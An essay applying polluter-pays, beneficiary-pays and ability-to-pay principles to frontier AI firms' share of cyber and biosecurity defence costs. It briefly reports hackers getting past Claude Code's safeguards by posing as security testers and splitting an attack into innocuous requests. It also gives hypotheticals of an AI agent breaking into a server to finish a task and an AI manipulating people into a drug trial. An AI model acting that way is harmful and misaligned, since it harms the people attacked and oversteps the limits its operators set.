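# Who should pay for defence against AI? The polluter-pays, beneficiary-pays and ability-to-pay principles applied to frontier AI firms

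## The cost of defending against AI and three answers to who should pay

Frontier firms are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The capabilities that make these models useful for programming and research also make some attacks easier, above all breaking into computer systems and, potentially, producing dangerous pathogens. Society has to spend money to prevent such attacks, withstand them or recover from them, and there is no settled rule on who should pay. Philosophers who write about climate change have argued over a similar question since the 1990s. Their main answers are that the cost should fall on those who caused the harm, those who gained from the activity behind it, or those who can best afford it.

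Spending on defence against biological attacks is still mostly precautionary, but the threat to software is already starting to impose costs, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows who is paying them.

### Project Glasswing and the people who repair the flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It kept the model from the public but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find flaws in their code before attackers had a comparable tool. By June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have such a model within six to twelve months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The examples on the launch page, Anthropic's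 *Project Glasswing* (2026), include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million in cash. The cash went to organisations that look after open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million in credits in August. Credits are hard to add to cash because they pay for running Claude, which presumably costs Anthropic less than the list price, and they can't be used to pay programmers. After the trial period, participants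 were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced, so some of what defenders spend comes back to Anthropic as revenue.

In its update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in a month. Separately, Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model listed 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical, so most of the suspected flaws they checked were real, though the model had overrated their severity fairly often.

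Repair has been much slower. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings, and Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, has preserved some of the May figures.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
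| Reported, no known patch (by subtraction) | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In a little over five months, the share of reports with a known fix doubled from about 6 to about 12 per cent, while the number without one roughly tripled. Some of those are false alarms, since 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside check. These are Anthropic's own numbers, and the security writer Bruce Schneier complained after the May update that the firm had withheld the details needed to judge its data (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Patrick Garrity's analysis for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which is separate from the dashboard that lists 629, but most of the reports have no known fix on either figure.

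How quickly flaws get patched seems to depend heavily on who owns the code. Business customers of Claude Security, a commercial scanning tool, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this to those companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually wait on volunteer maintainers, who look after a project and decide what goes into it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed time to design patches. Delay is dangerous because attackers can also study published flaws. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites an estimate from Anthropic's security team of roughly $2,000 for each working exploit that Mythos Preview built within hours from recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows.

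Daniel Stenberg, a software maintainer, founded and still leads curl, a program for transferring data with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and televisions. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in May that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day on average. In his weekly email of 18 May, he wrote that 18 had arrived within 24 hours on one Thursday that month, as many as used to arrive in two months two years earlier. For each report he has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code and draft a public advisory. He was already working 50-hour weeks, and his wife had begun to worry. He asked companies that build on curl to help fund it, but did not expect many to do so.

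In October Anthropic shifted still more of the checking to maintainers. It had found over 29,000 suspected flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand, and its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) named human validation as the bottleneck. Anthropic's new service, OSS Scanner, is free and voluntary, but it sends out findings that no person has reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told the outlet that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those people submit, and sometimes better.

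The curl team signed up and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was backwards, with a suggested patch that would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. Stenberg is glad to have the ordinary bugs fixed because that improves curl, but someone still had to read all 45 reports.

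AI has clearly added to curl's costs, but no single firm accounts for them, so it would be a mistake to charge Anthropic the whole amount. The first Mythos scan of curl found one low-severity problem, and the spring flood came from many people using many AI tools. Stenberg thinks someone else would probably have found the 45 if Anthropic had not.

### Which sums are known

Programmers fixed bugs and hospitals bought firewalls long before any of this, so only part of today's defence spending is in dispute. The sum at issue is the added cost: defence costs and remaining harm with AI, minus what both would have been without it. If $D$ stands for defence spending and $H$ for the harm that gets through anyway, then

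$$\text{added cost} = (D_{\text{with AI}} + H_{\text{with AI}}) - (D_{\text{without AI}} + H_{\text{without AI}}).$$

Anthropic's launch page gives a very rough estimate of $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime. Nearly all of that belongs in the second bracket, because it describes losses from before models like Mythos existed. Nobody can observe the second bracket for later years, so it has to be estimated. Anthropic hopes that AI will leave defenders with a permanent advantage. If it does, the added cost would be high for a few years and then turn negative, which would be a saving.

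The value of a given repair is also hard to estimate. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic's work and knew of attacks on only two of them. The patches may have arrived in time, or most of these flaws may have stayed harmless for decades even without them.

With that caution, the main kinds of defence costs look like this:

- Patching, which includes checking reports and getting users to install the fixes. The known sums are Anthropic's $4 million in cash and its credits, up to $135 million at face value. Spread over the 5,087 reports, the cash comes to a little under $800 each. The larger cost is probably the working time of maintainers and of software owners' staff, for which Anthropic's dashboard has no figure.
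- Support for weak operators, such as a water utility or a small hospital that depends on software and has little security staff. In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, some of them in water, power and healthcare, without putting a sum on the help.
- Pathogen detection: networks that pick up an outbreak early, together with the contact tracing that follows.
- Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment.

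The best starting point for detection and stockpiles is the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. The report lists both among the measures that would make societies more resilient, along with screening orders for synthetic DNA, but gives no prices. Prices alone would not show how much AI adds to the cost. A vaccine stockpile protects against natural outbreaks as well as AI-assisted attacks, so somebody would have to decide how much of its cost to attribute to AI.

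Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is a funding gap. The pledges they found include £4 million in seed grants from the UK's AI Security Institute, $50 million from OpenAI for causes such as AI literacy, and $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation for a range of causes, only one of which is technical work on resilience. They compare these with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 and pledges of $500 billion over four years for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The comparison shows the scale of the industry, but it is an odd measure of a funding gap, because a country's need for pathogen detection can't be worked out from what firms spend on data centres. A costed list of needs would be better evidence, and the same authors admit that there is little research on which of these measures work against AI risks.

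Their explanation of why money is short is more convincing. Developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their models create, and they have limited incentive and ability to pay for defence. The benefits of defence are spread so widely that each party is tempted to leave the spending to others. They treat the share of the burden that governments should carry as an open question for policymakers.

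### The three principles

Under the polluter-pays principle, those who contributed to a harm should bear its cost, usually in proportion to their contribution. It began as a rule about prices in 1972, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, recommended that governments make polluters pay for required pollution controls instead of subsidising them. The aim was to include the cost in the price of goods and to keep subsidies from distorting trade. The rule did not depend on blame, and factories could pass the cost on to their customers. Philosophers writing about climate change later interpreted the principle morally, arguing that those who emitted greenhouse gases owe something for the damage, including damage from emissions decades old.

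The beneficiary-pays principle assigns the cost of a harm to those who gained from the activity that caused it, even if they did not cause the harm themselves. It became prominent in climate ethics partly because many early emitters are dead, while people in industrial countries still benefit from wealth that early emissions helped create.

Under the ability-to-pay principle, those with the most resources should bear the cost, whoever caused it. This is an old idea about taxation. Adam Smith wanted subjects to support the state in proportion to their abilities. The principle entered climate politics through the 1992 United Nations climate convention, in which governments accepted that their duties depend on their "respective capabilities" as well as their responsibilities. Some philosophers apply it only to the part of the cost left over when those who caused it are unknown, out of reach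 or too poor to pay.

A principle is backward-looking if the duty to pay rests on something that has already happened. Beneficiary-pays and the moral version of polluter-pays are both backward-looking. Ability-to-pay is forward-looking, because it assigns a job that needs doing to whoever can do it at the least sacrifice. The OECD's version of polluter-pays, a price rule, is also forward-looking, since its purpose was to change what factories would do next.

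Suppose a new AI company has raised billions and released nothing, while an older one is nearly bankrupt and criminals have used its models for years. The older company owes most of the bill on a backward-looking view, but the new one owes most of it on the ability-to-pay view, even though it has not yet harmed anybody.

### Three routes from a firm to a harm

"AI caused this" can mean quite different things, and a firm's responsibility depends on which of them is true.

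A firm's own AI system may cause harm without any outsider asking it to. For example, a company gives an AI agent a programming task, and the agent breaks into another company's server to complete it.

A customer may misuse a hosted model, which runs on the firm's computers and is available to customers over the internet. For example, a criminal might persuade a chatbot to write a program that locks a hospital's files, then demand a ransom. The criminal chose the crime, but the firm took payment for the chatbot and could have monitored or closed the account.

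The capability may also spread to models the firm does not control, which is called diffusion here. Suppose a frontier firm is the first to build a model that can write such programs, and a year later a different developer publishes an open-weight model that can do the same. Anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters. If a gang uses that model in an attack, the frontier firm has no account to close and may never hear of the attack. Whether the firm owes anything for building the capability first is much less obvious than in the other two cases.

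### How far the climate comparison goes

The problem broadly resembles climate change in that many parties contribute to the harm and many people bear it. A single break-in might draw on a frontier firm's research, an open-weight model, a tool that a hobbyist built around it and a server that its owner never updated. Millions of people may each pay a little more for banking or insurance, and few could say whether AI was a cause. As with emissions, it is rarely possible to trace a particular loss to a particular contributor.

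The comparison with carbon emissions is weaker when it comes to dividing the cost among firms. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, and an emitter responsible for 3 per cent of the tonnes can be asked for 3 per cent of the cost. AI capability has no common unit. Training compute, revenue, user numbers and scores on a hacking test would rank the firms differently, and none of them measures harm. A large model with good safeguards may contribute less to attacks than a small one whose safeguards anyone can remove. Contributions also add up differently. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly as much damage as the one before, but once one freely available model can write a certain exploit, a second model with the same skill may change very little.

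The other difficulty is that AI capabilities also help defenders, whereas carbon dioxide emissions only add to warming. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. A fair account of a firm's contribution would have to weigh such repairs against the attacks, and the balance may differ between fields. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that in biology the attacker already has the advantage and that AI may increase it. A firm's model might therefore be a net benefit in software security but a net harm in biosecurity.

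## The polluter-pays case for charging frontier firms

Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, explains the appeal of the polluter-pays principle with the example that someone who spills rubbish in the street ought to clean it up. Applied to AI, the principle would mean that a frontier firm owes money because its models helped cause attacks and the spending needed to guard against them.

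### Historical responsibility for emissions

The philosopher Henry Shue made the climate case in 1999, in *Global Environment and International Inequality*. As Caney presents it, Shue argues that industrialised countries created an inequality by unilaterally imposing the costs of their emissions on other people, and that this justifies placing extra burdens on those countries to reverse the inequality.

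The same argument works fairly well for software. AI firms decided to build and sell tools that left Stenberg, the curl maintainer, with several times as many security reports, and nobody asked him whether he would take them on. If he has to absorb the extra work, the firms have in effect moved one of their business costs onto someone outside the business.

Eric Neumayer's version, from 2000, gives every human being, whenever and wherever they live, an equal share of nature's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. A country that has emitted more than its people's shares has a "historical emission debt". It's hard to see what the equivalent allowance would be for AI, since no firm is entitled to a share of other people's security. An AI version would presumably have to count a firm's entire contribution, with no allowance subtracted.

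Caney finds the polluter-pays principle attractive but incomplete, and he distinguishes two readings of it. On the individual reading, an actor who causes a particular harm pays for that harm. This fails for climate change because nobody can trace a given flood to a given power station. On the group reading, everyone who contributed to the total harm pays in proportion to their contribution, which requires knowing only the total and each share. Caney thinks only the group reading suits climate change, though he notes that the European Union's 2004 directive on environmental liability rejected it in favour of the individual one. In the case of AI, a hospital that sues over one attack relies on the individual reading, while a levy on the whole industry needs the group reading.

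Caney also asks who the polluter is. Shue and Neumayer charge countries, but the polluters could equally be the people who drive cars, the companies that burn fuel or the international institutions that promote growth. Caney expects the answer to include several kinds of actor. That seems right for AI too, where the candidates include the person typing the request, the firm that trained the model and the government that allowed its release.

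The gaps Caney finds in the polluter-pays principle matter to different degrees for frontier firms. One is that some emitters have died. Shue and Neumayer would charge descendants who still benefit from the emissions, but Caney replies that this replaces polluter-pays with beneficiary-pays. Frontier firms are young, so the problem hardly arises for them, though a bankrupt developer would raise it. Caney also rejects making today's polluters pay for all the harm, including what earlier polluters caused, because they would pay more than they owe. This objection also counts against charging a few well-known AI firms for harms that other developers caused. Another gap concerns contributors who could not have known of the harm. The last concerns very poor polluters. Caney thinks they should not have to pay, but that the duty applies again if they later become rich for unrelated reasons. He concludes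 that polluter-pays needs to be combined with other principles.

### Compensation and incentives

Everything so far has been about fairness to the people who bear the harm. Economists and many lawyers defend the same principle for a different reason, which is that firms behave more carefully when they pay for the damage they do. (Shue himself understood "polluter pays" as a rule about future pollution and did not use the label for his own argument. Caney's definition covers past and future pollution alike.)

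Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers know more about their models than any regulator does, and that the best way to get them to use that knowledge is to make them pay for the harm. He does not think this would slow useful work much. If a model's benefits are well above its risks, the developer and its customers can cover the expected damages, partly through higher prices, and carry on at about the same pace. Developers would slow down only as the expected damages approached the benefits, when, in his view, society should want them to.

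This argument depends on developers and their customers receiving most of the benefits. Suppose a model produces $10 billion of benefits and $3 billion of harm. Only $2 billion of the benefits go to the developer and its paying customers, and the rest go to people who use safer software without buying the model. A $3 billion charge would then stop a model whose benefits far exceed its harm. This problem could be serious because AI helps defenders who pay nothing for it.

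Fairness and incentives can also lead to different charges for the same events:

- Say a court can trace only one in four attacks to the firm behind the model, and each attack costs its victim $1 million. To give the firm the right incentive, the court should charge $4 million in each case it can trace. The victim in that case lost $1 million, and fairness to that victim supports no more.
- Two developers each publish a model good enough to add $100 million to defence costs, and the second adds nothing to what the first has done. If each pays for the difference its own release made, given the other's, neither pays anything. Their victims are still $100 million worse off, and a fair split would presumably be $50 million each.
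- A charge for a model released three years ago can compensate people, but it cannot change the decision to release it. At most it warns firms that similar charges may follow.

Weil's own proposal goes well beyond compensation. He worries that the threat of a lawsuit won't deter firms from risking catastrophes so large that no firm or insurer could pay for them, such as a million deaths, because a firm can't lose more than everything it has. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could have done far more. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate them and pay extra for the larger risk it had taken. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, such damages can deal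 with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with only ten near misses they would probably be too weak. The extra payment makes sense as an incentive but not as compensation, because nobody has suffered the catastrophe.

It seems best to base the total charge for defence costs on fairness, since the aim is to cover money that defenders and victims have actually lost. Incentives matter more when dividing that total among firms. A firm should be able to lower its share by being careful.

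### The sum to divide

On the group reading, a payer's charge is the added cost multiplied by its share of the total contribution. If $c_i$ is the contribution of payer $i$, then

$$\text{charge}_i = \text{added cost} \times \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

The denominator includes everyone who contributed, even those who will never pay. If the added cost is $600 million and one firm made 5 per cent of the total contribution, it owes $30 million, even if the other 95 per cent came from criminals and bankrupt start-ups. Leaving them out would shift their share of the cost to the remaining firms, which Caney called unfair.

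A hospital shows why the calculation should start from the added cost. It used to spend $2 million a year on computer security and now spends $3 million. The first $2 million has nothing to do with AI, and even the extra $1 million may be too much to charge, because wages rise and hospitals keep connecting more equipment to their networks. Say the hospital would have spent $2.4 million without AI. Say also that its expected losses from break-ins are $0.7 million a year, and would have been $0.5 million without AI. The added cost, in millions of dollars, is then

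$$(3.0 + 0.7) - (2.4 + 0.5) = 0.8.$$

A firm with 5 per cent of the total contribution would owe $40,000 of the $0.8 million added cost. If AI tools instead helped the hospital cut its losses to $0.3 million, the added cost would halve to $0.4 million.

Neither justification supports charging AI firms for all cyber losses. The hospital would have suffered most of its losses anyway, so AI firms have not wronged it by the full amount. A firm also can't reduce its bill by being careful if most of the bill is unrelated to its models. The $2.4 million figure is the weak point, because an AI firm would argue for $2.9 million and the hospital for $2 million, and no audit of the hospital's accounts could settle the dispute.

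### What to count as a contribution

The formula also needs a unit for $c_i$. Climate policy uses tonnes of emissions, but AI has at least four candidate units, each with a serious fault.

Charging firms for traced misuse comes closest to the polluter-pays principle. Investigators would count the attacks that used each firm's models and weight them by the damage done. But a firm that looks harder for misuse will tend to find more of it. Suppose criminals misuse two firms' models a hundred times each, doing the same damage each time, and one firm detects and reports 60 cases while the other reports five. The more vigilant firm would pay twelve times as much, which would give it a reason to look less hard. Outside investigators with access to both firms' records could reduce this problem, but not for open-weight models that people run on their own machines, where there may be no records at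 all. Traced misuse also leaves out costs that arise without an attack. Much of curl's extra work, for example, comes from people trying to report bugs.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easier to check and roughly tracks the model's capability. But it is a poor measure of harm because it doesn't account for safeguards, and a small model trained on a larger one's outputs could gain some of its hacking skill with very little compute. A charge on compute rewards efficient training, which may or may not be safer.

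Usage is a convenient basis for a charge because firms already count their customers, but nearly all use is harmless. The maker of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use for help with emails would pay far more than the maker of a small hacking tool with a thousand criminal users. Counting only security-related use would still include defenders, such as the Mozilla engineers who used Mythos Preview to fix Firefox.

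The remaining candidate is to charge for diffusion by charging the first firm to reach a capability. But that firm mostly just makes the capability arrive sooner. If a rival would have reached the same point eight months later, and the capability adds $50 million a month to costs once attackers have it, the first firm accounts for at most $400 million, however long the problem lasts. This assumes that it didn't also speed up everyone behind it. Reaching a capability also doesn't put it in attackers' hands, so the charge would treat Anthropic, which withheld Mythos Preview, like a firm that published everything on the first day. It would also give firms a reason to hide what their models can do.

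The least bad way to set the charge is probably to combine measures. Charges for hosted models could be based on traced misuse, if outsiders did the tracing. For other models, charges might be based on usage, weighted by how often the model helps with attacks in independent tests, so that better safeguards would lower the charge. The weights would still be rough, and someone would have to defend them in court.

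### Two proposals for AI

Kevin Frazier, who works on AI law at the University of Texas, has proposed something close to the group reading. In *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024), he suggested that states copy Vermont's new climate law, which bills large fossil fuel companies for part of the state's climate costs. If cyberattacks rose over the next five years and a meaningful fraction of them could be traced to advances in AI, the developers would pay part of what the public had spent on recovery. He would also charge large companies whose adoption of AI had contributed most to unemployment.

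Frazier rightly calls the tracing "a big assumption". His scheme requires showing only that advances in AI caused some fraction of the attacks, which is less than a lawsuit would require, but even that fraction depends on an estimate of how many attacks would have happened anyway. He is more optimistic about dividing the bill. By his count, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models, some with more than 100 million monthly users, so he considers those firms likely contributors to whatever problems follow. These figures are a reasonable way to identify possible contributors, but they don't determine how much each firm owes. Counting models would make a firm that released ten small translation models look worse than a firm with one very good hacking model.

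Weil relies on courts instead of a fund, so his proposal mostly follows the individual reading. To collect from a developer, a victim would have to show that a particular system caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Weil argues that under current law, if a fraudster used prompts to get around an OpenAI model's restrictions and run a huge scam, OpenAI would probably owe nothing if it had done the usual safety tests, even if its engineers knew the restrictions were unlikely to hold.

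Weil acknowledges that liability has limits. A developer that publishes a model's weights could plausibly be liable if someone uses that model, even in modified form, to do harm. But if publication only helps a rival catch up, and the rival's system then causes the harm, Weil sees no realistic claim against the original developer. He also doubts that liability can pay for public goods such as basic research, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. Much of the defence spending at issue here is for public goods. A pathogen detection network, for example, has to be built before an outbreak, when there is nobody to sue.

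### The climate superfund laws of Vermont and New York

Vermont and New York have tried to put the group reading into law. Frazier advised lawmakers interested in AI to watch the results, which two years later are discouraging for the states.

Vermont's law took effect in July 2024 without the governor's signature. It applies to companies that extract fossil fuel or refine crude oil, and to their legal successors. The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to climate change cost recovery* covers emissions from 1995 to 2024 and sets the threshold at one billion tonnes of greenhouse gases. It exempts companies with too little connection to Vermont for the state to charge them constitutionally. Every other company covered by the law owes its share of what climate change has cost the state, whether or not it did anything wrong, and the State Treasurer must calculate the total, according to The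 Commons, a local newspaper. The state takes each company's emissions from Carbon Majors, a database that Good Morning America describes as covering 122 large producers. The money is for adaptation projects, such as preparing communities for floods.

New York avoided having to calculate a total by setting one in the statute, at $75 billion, or $3 billion a year for 25 years. Its law of December 2024 also has a one-billion-ton threshold, but it covers emissions from 2000 to 2024 and counts those from extraction and refining anywhere in the world (Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues, *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act*, 2026). Each liable company's share of the $75 billion equals its share of all liable companies' combined emissions (Bond, Schoeneck & King, *New York Becomes Second State to Enact Climate Change Superfund Act*, 2025). A company with 4 per cent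 of those emissions would owe $3 billion, or $120 million a year. Companies below the threshold owe nothing, so those above it must pay the full $75 billion between them. Whether this overcharges them depends on how $75 billion compares with the state's full climate costs.

Some of the largest charges under the New York bill would have gone to foreign companies. In a 2023 memo reported by Green Energy Times (2025), the bill's sponsors put Saudi Aramco's charge at almost three times ExxonMobil's and also listed Russia's Lukoil.

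Twenty-two states and several industry groups sued. On 31 August 2026 Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that federal law overrides New York's law. She relied heavily on a 2021 decision by a federal appeals court rejecting New York City's claims against five oil companies, and found "very little daylight" between those claims and the new law. She concluded that states may charge for emissions from beyond their borders only where the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, allows it, and that the Act does not allow these charges. She added that charging foreign producers would intrude on the federal government's control of foreign affairs. On 23 September Judge P. Kevin Castel reached largely the same conclusions in a separate case brought by the federal government, and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law.

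New York argued that it was seeking compensation for past emissions, not regulating anyone. The fairness account of polluter-pays supports that distinction, since a bill for emissions from 2005 cannot reduce them, but neither judge accepted the argument. Castel held that imposing liability for worldwide emissions amounts to "de facto regulation" of them, in the words of Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026). The law professor Patrick Parenteau, quoted in Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026), argued that the 2021 decision did not bind Sannes and that other courts have severely criticised it.

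New York filed notices of appeal in both cases on 23 October (Legal 500, *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions*, 2026). A related case before the US Supreme Court, *Suncor v. Boulder County*, concerns whether federal law blocks state lawsuits over climate damage. The court had scheduled argument for 5 October and had not ruled by 20 November (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*, 2026). Vermont's law remained in force this autumn while a federal judge considered two challenges to it. She heard arguments in March but had not ruled when Gravel2Gavel reviewed the cases after the first New York decision (*Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*, 2026).

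Several other constitutional objections are still open. Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026) lists those that Sannes did not need to decide. The challengers say the law interferes with commerce between states, denies companies due process and equal protection, imposes excessive fines and takes property without compensation. They make most of the same claims in Vermont.

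These rulings would only partly apply to AI, because they rest on the Clean Air Act and Congress has passed no comparable statute for frontier models. A charge imposed by Congress would also avoid the conflict between state and federal law. A state that tried to bill a Chinese developer would still face the foreign affairs problem, and a charge on models that were lawful when firms released them might still face the due process complaint.

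### Whether the attacker is the real polluter

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its hosted programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers got the model's help by claiming to be doing legitimate security testing and splitting the work into small requests that looked harmless. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations.

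The hackers seem to be the polluters here. They chose the targets, lied to get help and broke Anthropic's rules, and Anthropic would have stopped them if it had understood what they were doing. Similarly, a shop that sells a kitchen knife does not owe damages for a stabbing. The climate superfund laws charge the companies that produce fuel, not the motorists who burn it, but they seem a poor precedent for charging the toolmaker, because fuel is meant to be burned, whereas Anthropic forbids using Claude to break into computers.

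One reply is that the misuse was foreseeable. Frontier firms test their models for hacking skills before release because they expect criminals and spies to want those skills. Frazier compares AI developers with car makers, who are liable for defects but not for accidents that are solely the driver's fault. He argues that a firm should not deploy a model if it can't make it resist being used for serious harm. As it stands, this rule is too strong, because no general-purpose model resists every trick and the rule would forbid them all. Makers of knives and ordinary security software can also foresee misuse. Foreseeability shows that an AI firm took a known risk, but another reason is needed for charging the firm and not a knife shop.

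Control better explains a firm's responsibility for misuse. A knife shop cannot control a knife after selling it, but Claude Code ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, and Anthropic's systems could in principle have refused each step of the attack that used it. Anthropic therefore shares responsibility for the harm that better monitoring would have prevented. The argument is much weaker for models that a firm does not run itself.

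Weil uses a related idea to distinguish AI from guns, whose makers Congress has protected since 2005 from liability for crimes committed with their products. He writes that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are working on safeguards that block harmful uses and allow good ones. The espionage campaign suggests that this contrast is less sharp in computer security. The hackers posed as defenders, which worked because an attacker and a defender may use the same words to ask for the weak points in a server. Safeguards can still help, for example by checking who the customer is, but a firm that blocked every such request would also shut out the people repairing software.

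American courts may not go as far as Frazier or Weil would like. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers liable without proof of carelessness, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks frontier firms are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

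The objection succeeds against charging the toolmaker for the whole loss. On the group reading, though, the hackers and the firm can both be polluters. If Anthropic's contribution to a $10 million loss was a tenth, it owes $1 million. The hackers owe much of the rest, and no foreign intelligence service will pay it. Their refusal doesn't increase Anthropic's contribution, so the polluter-pays principle gives no reason to charge Anthropic for their share.

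## The beneficiary-pays case for charging those who gain from AI

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, people and companies that gained from AI, including many that never built a model, could have to cover the share of defence costs that hackers owe but don't pay.

### Keeping the proceeds of someone else's wrong

The philosopher Daniel Butt, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, defends the beneficiary-pays principle with a story about a hedge. A woman leaves £1,000 and a note asking a topiarist to clip her hedge into a peacock. An enemy of hers swaps the note, so the topiarist clips the hedge of her neighbour, who is on holiday. The neighbour had meant to order the same peacock at the same price but forgot to post the letter. He comes home delighted, and when the woman knocks, he answers with the cash in an envelope, expecting the topiarist. She explains what happened and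 asks for the money.

Butt thinks the man should hand over the peacock, though he admits that the story divides audiences. Although the man didn't choose to receive it, he does choose whether to profit from the trick at her expense. Butt compares him to a householder who agrees that a bully was wrong to steal a child's ball and throw it over the fence, then refuses to give the ball back.

Butt claims only that benefiting from a wrong can create a duty to the victim. The duty arises when the wrongdoer can't put things right, and it ends once the victim is no longer worse off because of the wrong. It doesn't require the beneficiary to end up worse off than if the wrong had never happened.

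In *Have You Benefitted from Carbon Emissions?*, Atkins retells an older example of Butt's that separates beneficiary-pays from ability-to-pay. Four farmers on an island each need 200 kilos of crops a year. One works hard and grows 700, while the rest grow just enough. One of those three tries to divert an underground river from a second farmer's land to his own, but sends the water to the third by mistake. The third farmer harvests 400 kilos, the farmer who diverted the river dies, and the victim will starve without 200 kilos. The farmer with 700 could spare them most easily. Atkins thinks the farmer with 400 should provide them, because his extra 200 came from the victim's water.

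Gains and losses from AI rarely match up. When a criminal uses a model to lock a hospital's files, the ransom goes to the criminal, and the model's developer may have earned $20 from a subscription.

### Unjust and wrongful enrichment

Edward Page tried to make the principle more exact by borrowing from private law, which governs disputes between individuals. *Give it up for climate change* (Page, 2012) outlines two versions for states, one based on unjust enrichment and the other on wrongful enrichment. *Benefiting at the Expense of Climate Change* (Page, 2024) sets out the legal steps in detail.

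Unjust enrichment doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. Suppose a customer accidentally pays her plumber's £300 bill twice.

1. The plumber is enriched, because he has £300 more than the job earned him.
2. The gain is at the customer's expense, since the money came from her account.
3. It is unjust for him to keep it, because she never meant to pay twice and he has no other right to the money.
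4. He must return it, less any reasonable costs of receiving it. He doesn't have to compensate her for other losses.
5. He may have a defence. If he honestly believed the money was his and spent it on a holiday he wouldn't otherwise have taken, he may not have to repay it. Lawyers call this a change of position. A travel agent who sold him the holiday at a fair price can keep the money too.

Wrongful enrichment starts from a breach of duty. Suppose a man has the key to his neighbour's empty flat so he can water her plants, and he secretly lets the flat to tourists for £500.

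1. He is enriched by the rent.
2. The gain came from a breach of his duty to her, because he used her property without permission. It doesn't matter that she lost nothing and would never have let the flat herself.
3. He must give her the profit, even though the money was never hers.
4. He has few defences. He can't say he spent the rent in good faith, because he knew he had no right to it.

Many gains fall under neither heading. Page borrows the example of a man whose flat stays warm because his downstairs neighbour heats hers. He gains from her spending but owes her nothing.

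In 2012 Page preferred the unjust enrichment version for climate change, partly because early emitters didn't know they were doing harm. By 2024 he had concluded that neither legal doctrine fits, because no emitter received a mistaken payment and most emissions broke no law. He now defends a moral version of wrongful enrichment, which holds that large companies and states wrongly profited by overusing an atmosphere they knew others relied on. He suggests recovering those profits through a windfall tax on large corporations, paid into an international fund.

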